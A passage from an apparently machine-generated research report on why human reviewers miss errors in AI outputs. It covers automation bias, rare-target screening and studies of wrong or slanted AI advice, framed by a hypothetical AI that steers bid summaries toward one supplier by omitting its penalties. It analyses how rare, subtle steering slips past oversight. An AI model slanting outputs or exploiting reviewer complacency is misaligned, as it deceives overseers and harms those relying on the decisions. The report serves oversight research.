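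Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7 for the others. They gained more on the events that the aid got right than they lost on those it got wrong. An organisation worried only about accidental errors would therefore benefit from such an aid. But steering can target particular items, so reviewers could become more accurate on average while missing more of the outputs that matter most.

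Skitka then tried several remedies with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. On average, crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and having a second person made no significant difference to either figure. If two people had each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, the pair would have missed only about 10%. The test was hard on the pairs because the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work on and only the pilot could press the buttons. But the result supports the earlier warning against assuming that two reviewers fail independently.

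Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce their errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 after the standard training, but they missed just as many events that the aid did not announce. This may be because an instruction gives people an occasion to check, and they have no such occasion when the aid misses an event. The lamp summary is closer to a missed event, because nothing on the page prompts the reviewer to ask about Norgate's penalties.

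Professional pilots relied too heavily on automation despite their experience. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft on simulated flights. The route ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the displays were much like those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could show whether an engine was on fire. When the warning system falsely announced a fire during the flight, virtually all of them shut down an engine. They also missed about 55% of the automation failures that triggered no alert. Some later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared, so a reviewer's account of what she checked may be unreliable too.

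The false fire warning probably makes the pilots look worse than they were. Shutting down a healthy engine is usually much less dangerous than letting a burning one run, so a cautious pilot has good reason to act on weak evidence. This does not excuse their performance on the unannounced failures, which more closely resemble steered output.

### Attention as the common cause

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. A person with several things to do gives less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. She then misses problems the machine fails to flag and follows its wrong instructions without checking them. She may look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Because most unchecked outputs are fine, she has little reason to change until she notices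 a failure. The size of these effects depends on the person, the situation and the machine.

This account fits the gauge experiments well, since constant reliability was harmful only when other tasks competed for attention. The results from the pilots and the student pairs also support the claims that automation bias affects experts and teams. Parasuraman and Manzey further state that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. Explaining the errors did not eliminate it in Skitka's students, who still followed more than two in five wrong instructions, but it cut the number they followed by a third, which would be worthwhile in a real review.

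### From gauges to pages

Checking was very easy in these experiments because the correct answer was on the same screen, people knew it was reliable, and they could read it at a glance. Checking the lamp summary properly means going through 180 pages of bids. If people don't look at a gauge a few inches away, they seem unlikely to read through the bids routinely.

On the other hand, a page stays in view while the reviewer thinks. Gartenberg and colleagues found that people became slower as the session went on, and that some of their misses came from running out of time. The students' eye movements showed that they looked at both letters less often in later blocks, but the letters were on view for only about half a second. A tired reviewer who sets her own pace could take longer over each page and miss no more than before. A daily quota weakens that protection, because a reviewer with three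 minutes for each summary has a deadline even if nobody enforces it page by page.

Reading may also hold attention better than watching a pointer on a dial, because the pages differ and their content can be interesting. But a reviewer can be interested in the content without being suspicious of it. Reviewers have to follow a summary's account of repair times while also looking for what it leaves out, and these two tasks may compete for attention much as the joystick and gauge tasks did. If so, giving reviewers no other duties would not fully recreate the single-task condition in which people did well. None of these experiments tested this.

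The finding about constant reliability is probably the most relevant to AI systems. In the national agency, 1,998 of each day's 2,000 summaries are free of steering, so the system's reliability in this respect is nearly constant. Parasuraman and colleagues (1992) thought that complacency could also limit people's performance when automation that is at least 99% reliable fails completely. A system that steers very rarely would benefit from this complacency without doing anything to deceive the reviewer, since its good work on other pages would be enough. Occasional accidental errors might keep her more alert, though they could also teach her to look only for wrong figures.

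The experiments also lasted only hours, while reviewers may work with the same system for months. The alternating automation kept people watchful over four half-hour sessions, but they might eventually have got used to the alternation.

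## Rare targets and long sessions in baggage and cancer screening

Airport screeners and radiologists spend much of their working time looking for things that are rarely there. Of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America, three or four are likely to have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, screeners and radiologists have training, experience and strong reasons not to miss anything. They still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but long sessions seem to hurt their performance much less than the vigilance experiments would suggest.

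### Rare weapons in simulated luggage

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) asked people to search simulated X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. Misses rose considerably when the share of bags containing a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. This was mainly because people became less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon, according to the summary of the analysis in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021).

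Many experiments have since found the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change in prevalence alone can raise miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more. The paper combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications and finds that people used a much stricter criterion for reporting a target when targets were rare, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly.

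A leading account of the effect involves two thresholds, the criterion and how long a person searches before deciding that nothing is there. Eye-tracking studies support the idea that people give up sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer of the objects in each image under those conditions. In document review, giving up early could do more damage than a strict criterion, because a reviewer who stops at the end of the lamp summary never opens the bids.

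The usual formula for d′ can be misleading. In some baggage studies d′ was higher when weapons were rare, as if people searched both better and faster when there was less to find. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, considers this implausible. A more likely explanation is that bags with weapons vary more in how suspicious they look than harmless bags do, so the two bell curves have different widths. Buser tested 71 professional screeners on bags of which either an eighth or half contained weapons. The screeners caught fewer weapons and raised fewer false alarms when weapons were rarer. After allowing for the unequal widths, Buser attributes the difference to a change in the screeners' criterion.

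Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found the effect in US airport security officers too. They tested 125 newly trained officers as part of their final evaluation, and the officers detected weapons better when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the size of the criterion shift.

The average shift may be an overestimate, however. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which could mean that studies with weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the experiments set prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%, whereas only 0.1% of the national agency's summaries are steered. The shift grew as the gap in prevalence widened, so it could be larger at the agency's lower prevalence.

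A particular kind of target can be far rarer than targets as a whole. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, give the example of architectural distortion, a sign of possible breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. They examined millions of searches and found that people were highly prone to miss exceptionally rare items. If steering takes many forms, each form will be rarer than steering as a whole.

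### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

The best evidence from real work comes from a Boston hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, took 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and added them to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported noticing that a case was not genuine. Nine months after the last added case, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

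The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one laboratory reader, and seven were found by all six, so the signs of cancer were visible in the images.

Evans and colleagues did not calculate d′, but their error rates imply about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If the radiologists had become stricter without losing discrimination, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic, so a stricter criterion leaves much of the rise in misses unexplained. But each case was read only once in the clinic, so the clinic d′ has a margin of error of roughly half a point either way, and the apparent loss of discrimination could be chance. An earlier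 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues varied prevalence without changing the setting and found no loss of discrimination.

The main weakness of the Boston study is that it compared work in the clinic with work in a laboratory, where a missed cancer could not hurt anyone. Evans and colleagues argue that this difference should have made people more careful in the clinic. But radiologists with a full list of patients may have less time for each image than volunteers in a quiet room. The study therefore measures the combined effect of rarity and ordinary working conditions, which is arguably more useful for planning human review than the effect of rarity alone.

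*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a much larger change in false alarms. The study used 758 mammograms from routine screening in Stockholm, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists reread them without knowing the proportion of cancers. Two people read each mammogram, and if either flagged it, two of the three discussed whether to recall the woman. The original screening had used the same procedure.

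Six weeks later the radiologists read the mammograms again, this time with an AI system's scores and markings. The table gives the results of both studies, with d′ and the criterion calculated from the error rates. A positive criterion means readers were reluctant to flag.

| Setting | Share with cancer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, clinic | about 1% | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | +0.2 |
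| Boston, laboratory | 50% | 88% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Stockholm, original screening | routine screening level | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | +0.9 |
| Stockholm, study without AI | 50% | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Stockholm, study with AI | 50% | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | +0.2 |

In both cities, readers were more willing to flag a case when cancer was common. But discrimination (d′) in the laboratory was better than in the original screening in Boston and much worse in Stockholm. The Stockholm study used different readers from the original screening and withheld the women's earlier mammograms, biopsy history and reported symptoms. The missing background probably accounts for much of the fall in d′.

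The AI system also shifted the radiologists' criterion for calling a case suspicious. The system gave scores from 0 to 100, and an earlier study had set the cut-off so that it raised about as many false alarms as an average radiologist in routine screening. With its advice, the radiologists changed 168 individual readings from suspicious to clear, 111 of them correctly, and only six from clear to suspicious. After discussion, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI and found 16 that they had missed without it. Practice may explain part of the change, because everyone read without the AI first. Still, the results suggest that a machine's opinion can make people less willing to flag a case, much as rarity does.

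These experiments suggest that a test in which half the items are bad will overstate the share of bad items a reviewer catches at work. If an agency's staff caught 88% of steered summaries while training on equal numbers of steered and sound ones, the agency should expect a lower rate in their normal work.

### When people widen a vague category

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. At first, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range. After 200 dots, the researchers gradually reduced that share to 6%, and people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. They did so even when told that blue dots would become less common, and even when asked to be consistent and offered a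 bonus for doing so.

In another of the seven experiments, participants acted as an ethics board and decided whether to approve each of 240 written study proposals. For some participants, unethical proposals became rarer after the first 96. By the end, these participants were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start, while those who saw a constant mix were not. This task resembles reviewing AI summaries more closely than a search for guns does, because participants had to read a text and apply a standard with no sharp boundary.

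Lyu and colleagues traced the contradiction between these results and the baggage experiments to feedback. They had 51 people judge coloured dots with and without feedback after each answer on whether it was right. As blue dots became rare, people with feedback called fewer ambiguous dots blue, and people without it called more of them blue. In both cases d′ stayed about the same. They proposed that people without feedback notice only that they keep saying "no" and try to correct for it, whereas people with feedback can see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

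In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal white blood cells. When these cells became less common, feedback made both groups stricter about calling a cell abnormal, though it affected the professionals less. Without feedback, neither group changed much. But people who already know that a target is rare tend to become stricter even without feedback, and this probably happened to the Boston radiologists.

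When steering is rare, reviewers of AI outputs could become either more or less willing to flag it. They rarely learn whether a decision was right, and "slanted" is about as vague as "unethical", so after months of reading pages without steering they might start to flag every odd emphasis. This would catch some subtle steering but raise many more false alarms. However, most reviewers probably assume that steering is rare, which would make them less willing to flag it. Levari's participants also saw plenty of clear examples before those became rare, whereas a reviewer who has never seen a confirmed case of steering starts with a less definite idea of what counts. No experiment has yet shown which tendency is stronger in reviewers of AI outputs.

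### Hour-long sessions at the X-ray screen

European rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Screeners then take a ten-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint. Buser suspects that the limit comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, in which performance often declines after 15 to 20 minutes. American officers work in sessions of up to 30 minutes. Speed, Silva and colleagues write in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* that the origin of that limit is unclear.

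In Buser's study, 71 screeners completed two hour-long tests several weeks apart. One group worked for the whole hour, and the other took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Detection did not decline in either group, and the breaks did not affect it. Discrimination improved slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because people needed time to warm up. When only an eighth of the bags contained a weapon, false alarms fell between the first and second 20-minute periods, as screeners adjusted to a prevalence they already knew from their instructions. Those who worked without breaks reported more distress, which might affect performance over weeks or months.

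Long sessions also seem to change the criterion. Ghylin and colleagues (2007) tested screeners over four hours and found fewer hits, fewer false alarms and faster responses in the fourth hour than in the first, but no decline in discrimination.

Two studies measured detection at working airports, where software inserts fake threats into images of passengers' bags. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed sessions of up to 30 minutes and found that hit rates fell by two percentage points, but only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, or about one every 11 seconds. They had no false-alarm rates, so the cause of the fall is unclear.

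Buser then followed 41 screeners for four months at a European airport where staff viewed the images in a separate room. Twenty-two could work for up to an hour at a time, and 19 kept to the 20-minute rule. Hit rates again fell over time only when images came quickly. Screeners also became faster and rejected fewer bags as a session went on. People who worked longer sessions did not report more distress, but individuals differed widely in how long they wanted to work and how well they performed. Buser suggests extending the limit to 30 or 40 minutes rather than a full hour.

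The airport results may be better than they would have been if screeners had to work the full hour, because those in the longer sessions could stop when they felt tired or lost concentration.

### Changing the order of mammograms

The CO-OPS trial (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2016) looked for the effects of fatigue on a much larger scale, in the English breast screening programme. Two people read each woman's mammograms, working through them in batches. If both follow the same order and both tire, the women at the end of the batch get two tired readers. In half of the trial, the second reader used a different order from the first, so that the two would be most tired when reading different women's mammograms.

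The trial covered nearly 1.2 million women at 46 centres. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of the women when the orders differed and 0.87% when they were the same. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was large enough that a relative improvement of more than about 5% is unlikely. Changing the order also had no significant effect on how many women the readers recalled for more tests.

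This null result is also consistent with a small decline in each reader's alertness, because one reader in a pair can catch what the other misses. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2024) tracked detection through the batches and found no sign of a vigilance decrement. As the 360 readers worked through a batch, they became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they flagged did not change significantly.

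### Why long sessions do less harm at work

The most likely explanation is that an X-ray image, like a page of text, stays in view when the reader's attention lapses. Someone whose mind wanders for five seconds can look again, whereas in a typical vigilance experiment a moment's inattention can mean a miss. The two airport studies support this, since hit rates fell only when images came quickly. However, tired people did not need to slow down to maintain their hit rate, as screeners and mammogram readers both became faster as they went on.

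In the prevalence experiments, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even though they could often look for as long as they wanted. A reviewer with plenty of time may therefore stay just as good at recognising steering all afternoon, but from the start require too much evidence before flagging it.

Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) gave students an X-ray search task with different break schedules and found no differences in performance between the schedules, much as Buser did with professionals. The students didn't have years of practice, which suggests that the kind of task matters more than the searcher's experience.

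Short batches may have helped the mammogram readers in the CO-OPS trial, where a typical batch contained about 35 cases. At roughly a minute per case, the reading time in an earlier study that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite, a batch would take a little over half an hour. Performance in laboratory tasks usually declines sooner than that, but the readers could also pause between cases. A batch is only part of a working day, so the trial provides little evidence about how someone performs on their fifth batch.

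How researchers measure performance may hide some of the decline. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the inserted threat images looked unrealistic. Screeners might notice the editing without searching the bag properly, so tired screeners could keep catching these images while missing real weapons. But Buser found in a large set of airport data that scores on inserted images can validly measure how well screeners detect real objects in covert tests. Laboratory studies that report only hits can instead exaggerate fatigue.

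For AI review, these results make the length of a session less worrying than the number of pages someone has to clear in it.

### From tumours and weapons to slanted text

Like a tumour or a weapon, steered text is rare, its signs are often ambiguous, and it can do great harm if missed. Reviewers have to read many harmless items to find it, usually at their own pace. The shift in criterion has appeared with letters, bags, faces and blood cells, so there is good reason to expect it with text too, though its size is harder to predict.

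The greatest difference from steered AI outputs is that weapons and tumours have a known appearance. Airport screeners work from a list of prohibited items. The list is long and changes as new threats emerge, and knives vary in shape, but people agree on what a knife is. Radiologists can learn from thousands of cases in which a biopsy showed whether the patient had cancer. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe place search tasks on a scale from those with a clear standard, such as finding a gun, to those without one, such as deciding whether a proposal is ethical. They put cancer detection somewhere in the middle. Judging whether a summary is slanted belongs near the end of the scale that lacks a clear standard.

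A reviewer therefore has no clear picture of steering to compare the lamp summary with, because an honest writer could have produced every sentence in it. Practice may not help much either, since nobody tells her which of last month's pages were steered. Both problems should make steered pages harder to tell from honest ones, so the 70% hit rate in the Boston clinic is probably too optimistic for subtle steering, though the two tasks differ too much to say by how much.

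The evidence a reviewer needs may also be outside the output under review. The cancers that the Boston radiologists missed in the clinic were all visible on the images they read, whereas the lamp summary omits Norgate's penalties altogether.

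## Experiments that give professionals wrong or slanted machine advice

Professionals who use AI often see its opinion beside the evidence they have to judge. In several experiments, researchers made some of those opinions wrong and counted how often participants followed them. Participants usually had everything they needed to correct the AI, which made their task easier than checking the lamp summary, where the penalties appear only in the bids. They still followed a large share of the wrong advice, and less experienced participants followed more of it.

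### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean benign and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. Each mammogram came with a category presented as an AI system's suggestion, though the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

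When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced group was right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced group 24.8% and the very experienced group 45.5%.

A radiologist who gives the wrong category after a correct suggestion must have rejected that suggestion, so the inexperienced group rejected about 20% of the correct suggestions. They also corrected about 20% of the wrong ones, though they may have rejected more and replaced them with another wrong category. On these figures, their disagreement with the machine was hardly a sign that it had made a mistake. The very experienced group rejected about 18% of correct suggestions and corrected 46% of wrong ones, which implies a d′ of at least 0.8.

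The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Correct suggestions probably raised accuracy, so wrong ones likely lowered it by less than the gap between the two conditions, which ranged from 37 to 60 percentage points.

A machine can also mislead people by failing to mark something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the median share of cancers readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The readers also gave these cases less visual attention. A missing mark, like the events that Skitka's automated aid failed to announce, is more similar to the lamp summary than a wrong category is.

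### How far experience protects people

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, compared readings with and without AI, which the mammogram experiment did not do. Nine radiologists each checked the same 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. They read every scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software was a commercial product, and it had made its errors in ordinary use. On half of the scans, it had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm. The radiologists first saw five examples in which the software was right, and they were told to look at its markings before they read the scan.

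The trainees, who had no more than a year of neuroradiology experience, changed their judgements most. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of 30 readings of the harmless spots with the AI markings, compared with 9 of 30 without. The three very experienced neuroradiologists were certain that a spot was harmless in 19 of 30 readings, both with the markings and without.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Every case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Some residents saw one version of a case and the rest saw the other, so the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the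 results. In cases where the patient had cancer, residents in their first three years chose the right next step 92% of the time when the estimate was reasonable and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, barely changed their decisions.

The table compares the three studies. For the aneurysm study, it gives the share of readings in which radiologists were certain that a harmless spot was harmless.

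| Study | Readers | Compared with | Right without wrong advice | Right with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | Correct advice | 80% | 20% |
| | Moderately experienced | Correct advice | 81% | 25% |
| | Very experienced | Correct advice | 82% | 46% |
| Kim and colleagues | Trainees | No advice | 63% | 23% |
| | Certified radiologists | No advice | 60% | 47% |
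| | Certified neuroradiologists | No advice | 63% | 63% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Residents, years 1–3 | Correct advice | 77% | 45% |
| | Residents, years 4–5 | Correct advice | 91% | 89% |

Experience helped in all three studies, but Dratsch's very experienced radiologists still got most of the wrongly labelled images wrong. The kind of error may partly explain the difference. Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms, which Dratsch's experts also resisted fairly well. When the suggested category was too high, their average bias score was 1.2, compared with 4.0 for the inexperienced group. A radiologist can also inspect a marked spot directly, whereas a category sums up a whole image and may differ only slightly from the next one. Kim's study also had three neuroradiologists reading ten scans with false alarms, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

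Many of the radiologists in Kim's study worried little about aneurysms the software might miss, because they assumed its makers had designed it to catch nearly all of them. The researchers chose the scans to study false alarms, so the experiment does not show whether experience would have protected radiologists who relied on that assumption.

Experience probably helps because it gives people an opinion of their own to compare with the machine's. Advanced residents' median confidence in the AI estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was reasonable and 1 when it was wrong. Early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3, so they had some doubts about the wrong estimates, but they often followed them anyway. These results are consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, as long as the effect on experts is smaller.

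An experienced purchasing officer may likewise expect a bid summary to cover late-repair penalties and ask why they are missing. None of the three studies tested that kind of expertise, because the readers had the relevant image or description in front of them.

People may also lose the skill that protects them if they come to depend on the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. After clinics began to use AI routinely, their doctors, when working without it, found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes may have contributed to the drop.

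Even a reviewer who recognises an error may not act on it. Two of the radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they doubted because of the possible legal consequences. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. Someone who rejects an AI summary of the bids could also have to justify that decision to the committee, which is harder when the summary seems one-sided than when it gets a price wrong.

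### Physicians with training in AI

Organisations can train people in AI much faster than they can teach them a subject. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

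Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, graded the answers on the quality of the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Participants' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

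These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did not affect scores in those cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors. If the errors could mislead only those physicians, their scores fell by about 40 points on each flawed case. These rough calculations suggest that the headline figure understates how much scores fall when a physician reads a wrong recommendation.

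Every participant had taken the training, so the trial does not show that the training was useless. An untrained group might have done even worse.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information would mislead physicians in this way. Scores might have fallen just as far if a textbook or a senior colleague had given the same wrong diagnosis, in which case special trust in machines would not be needed to explain the drop. The trial cannot rule this out because both groups received advice from ChatGPT and only its correctness differed.

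To settle the question, researchers would need a group that receives the same recommendations, including the errors, but is told they come from a human colleague. If physicians who believe the advice comes from AI do worse than this group, the difference would be due to the machine label. A third group with no advice would show how many cases physicians get wrong by themselves. Judging by the precision of the original trial, about 60 physicians per group would give a good chance of detecting a five-point difference between the machine and human labels.

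The experiment with Greek teachers described earlier did compare the two labels, and the machine label did extra harm only when the proposed mark was too harsh. So part of the effect can be specific to machine advice, at least in marking.

Why the physicians accepted many of the errors matters little for estimating how many bad outputs will get past an organisation's reviewers, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. If people trust machines too much, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI should help. If they are easily misled by any plausible wrong answer, they need a way to check it, and replacing the AI with a human assistant would not solve the problem.

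### A diagnostic model with a consistent slant

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) used models that were systematically wrong. This is closer to steering than the errors described so far, which did not serve any single goal. One of the models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

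The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, they read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw the test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. They judged two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a slanted one. In a final case, they received advice from an imaginary colleague.

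Participants' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate without AI. Compared with that baseline, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the slanted models lowered it by 11.3. The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, reports that the loss was mainly in specificity, meaning participants diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Showing participants which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on did not significantly change the loss.

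Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. But even someone who knew this would have had trouble recognising the slant from three cases, because a false prediction of pneumonia in one 84-year-old looks like an ordinary mistake. An auditor with past predictions could look for the pattern by comparing the model's results for older and younger patients across many cases. A clinician can only judge whether her patient has pneumonia, though judging that well would be enough to prevent the harm.

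The same applies to the purchasing office if its AI system favours Norgate. A reviewer with one summary has to find the missing penalties, while a colleague who reads 50 summaries might notice that Norgate's weaknesses rarely appear. Jabbour and colleagues did not compare these two kinds of review, and the comparison would be harder with text than with a patient's age, because someone would first have to decide what counts as a weakness.

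### Recruiters and lenders who knew about the slant

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals who choose whom to hire or lend to. The researchers first had 528 "applicants" in Italy and Germany add numbers for five minutes and then play a game in which they received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return to the lender. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

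The researchers then recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had recommendations from a fair model and a third from a generic one. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did more sums correctly or returned more money.

The researchers told people given the generic model that it took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the grade the model gave each characteristic. Because the slant was disclosed, this report's definition counts the recommendations as slanted but not steered.

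The slant affected the decisions anyway. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women. The fair model removed this preference, and the generic model turned it into a preference for men. The generic model also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. Yet even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they were no more likely to follow a fair model than a generic one.

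Reviewers can reject much of a model's advice and still pass on its slant. Suppose a model recommends the man in each of 100 male-female pairs, and reviewers who would otherwise have chosen men and women equally often follow it 55 times. They have rejected 45 recommendations, but men still get 55 of the 100 jobs. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are removing a slant, since they may be overriding for unrelated reasons. Some of the professionals' overrides reflected their own preferences for applicants of a particular gender or nationality.

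The fuller account, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), adds a result more relevant to detection. After making their choices, the professionals rated the AI's fairness. Despite the warning, the ratings did not differ significantly between those who used a fair model and those who used a discriminatory one.

Some participants may have noticed the slant and accepted it. Most would have earned more by always following either model than by making their own choices. The 13 who were interviewed saw their role as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. Nobody had asked participants to prevent discrimination, so the experiment shows how people behave when they know about a slant and have a financial reason to tolerate it. Reviewers whose job was to remove the slant might have done much better,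 but they would rarely know in advance what it was.

The EU Policy Lab, the Commission unit behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports that conclusion for the kind of oversight it tested, in which a person makes the final choice and no one checks the pattern across decisions. Counting the men and women chosen over several hundred decisions would have easily revealed the slant, even if no single decision looked wrong.

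### The cost of ignoring good advice

A reviewer who ignored the machine would avoid all of these errors, but would lose its help when it was right. In the aneurysm study, false alarms misled the trainees most, but the trainees also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Across all nine radiologists, the share found rose from 88% to 97%, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

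Trials with real patients have found gains too. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which nearly 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by the standard two readers or with AI support. With AI support, readers found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. Sánchez considers this evidence of benefit stronger than the evidence of harm, which comes mostly from small or non-randomised studies.

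People can also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial using written cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. Sánchez notes that the model alone scored 92%. Physicians may therefore fail to use much of what a model gets right in one experiment and accept many of its errors in another, and a general instruction to trust AI less would address only the second problem.

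In Jabbour's study, the standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points and the slanted models lowered it by 11.3. If these effects stay the same whatever the mix of standard and slanted predictions, clinicians would be more accurate on average with AI as long as fewer than roughly one prediction in five was slanted. If one in 1,000 were slanted, as in the national agency, they would keep nearly all of the gain.

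Average accuracy alone would therefore justify keeping the system. But, as with Skitka's aid, average performance can improve while performance on the most important outputs gets worse. Ideally, reviewers would rely on the machine where an error would do little harm and check it closely where someone could gain from slanting its output.

### Error rates, stakes and time

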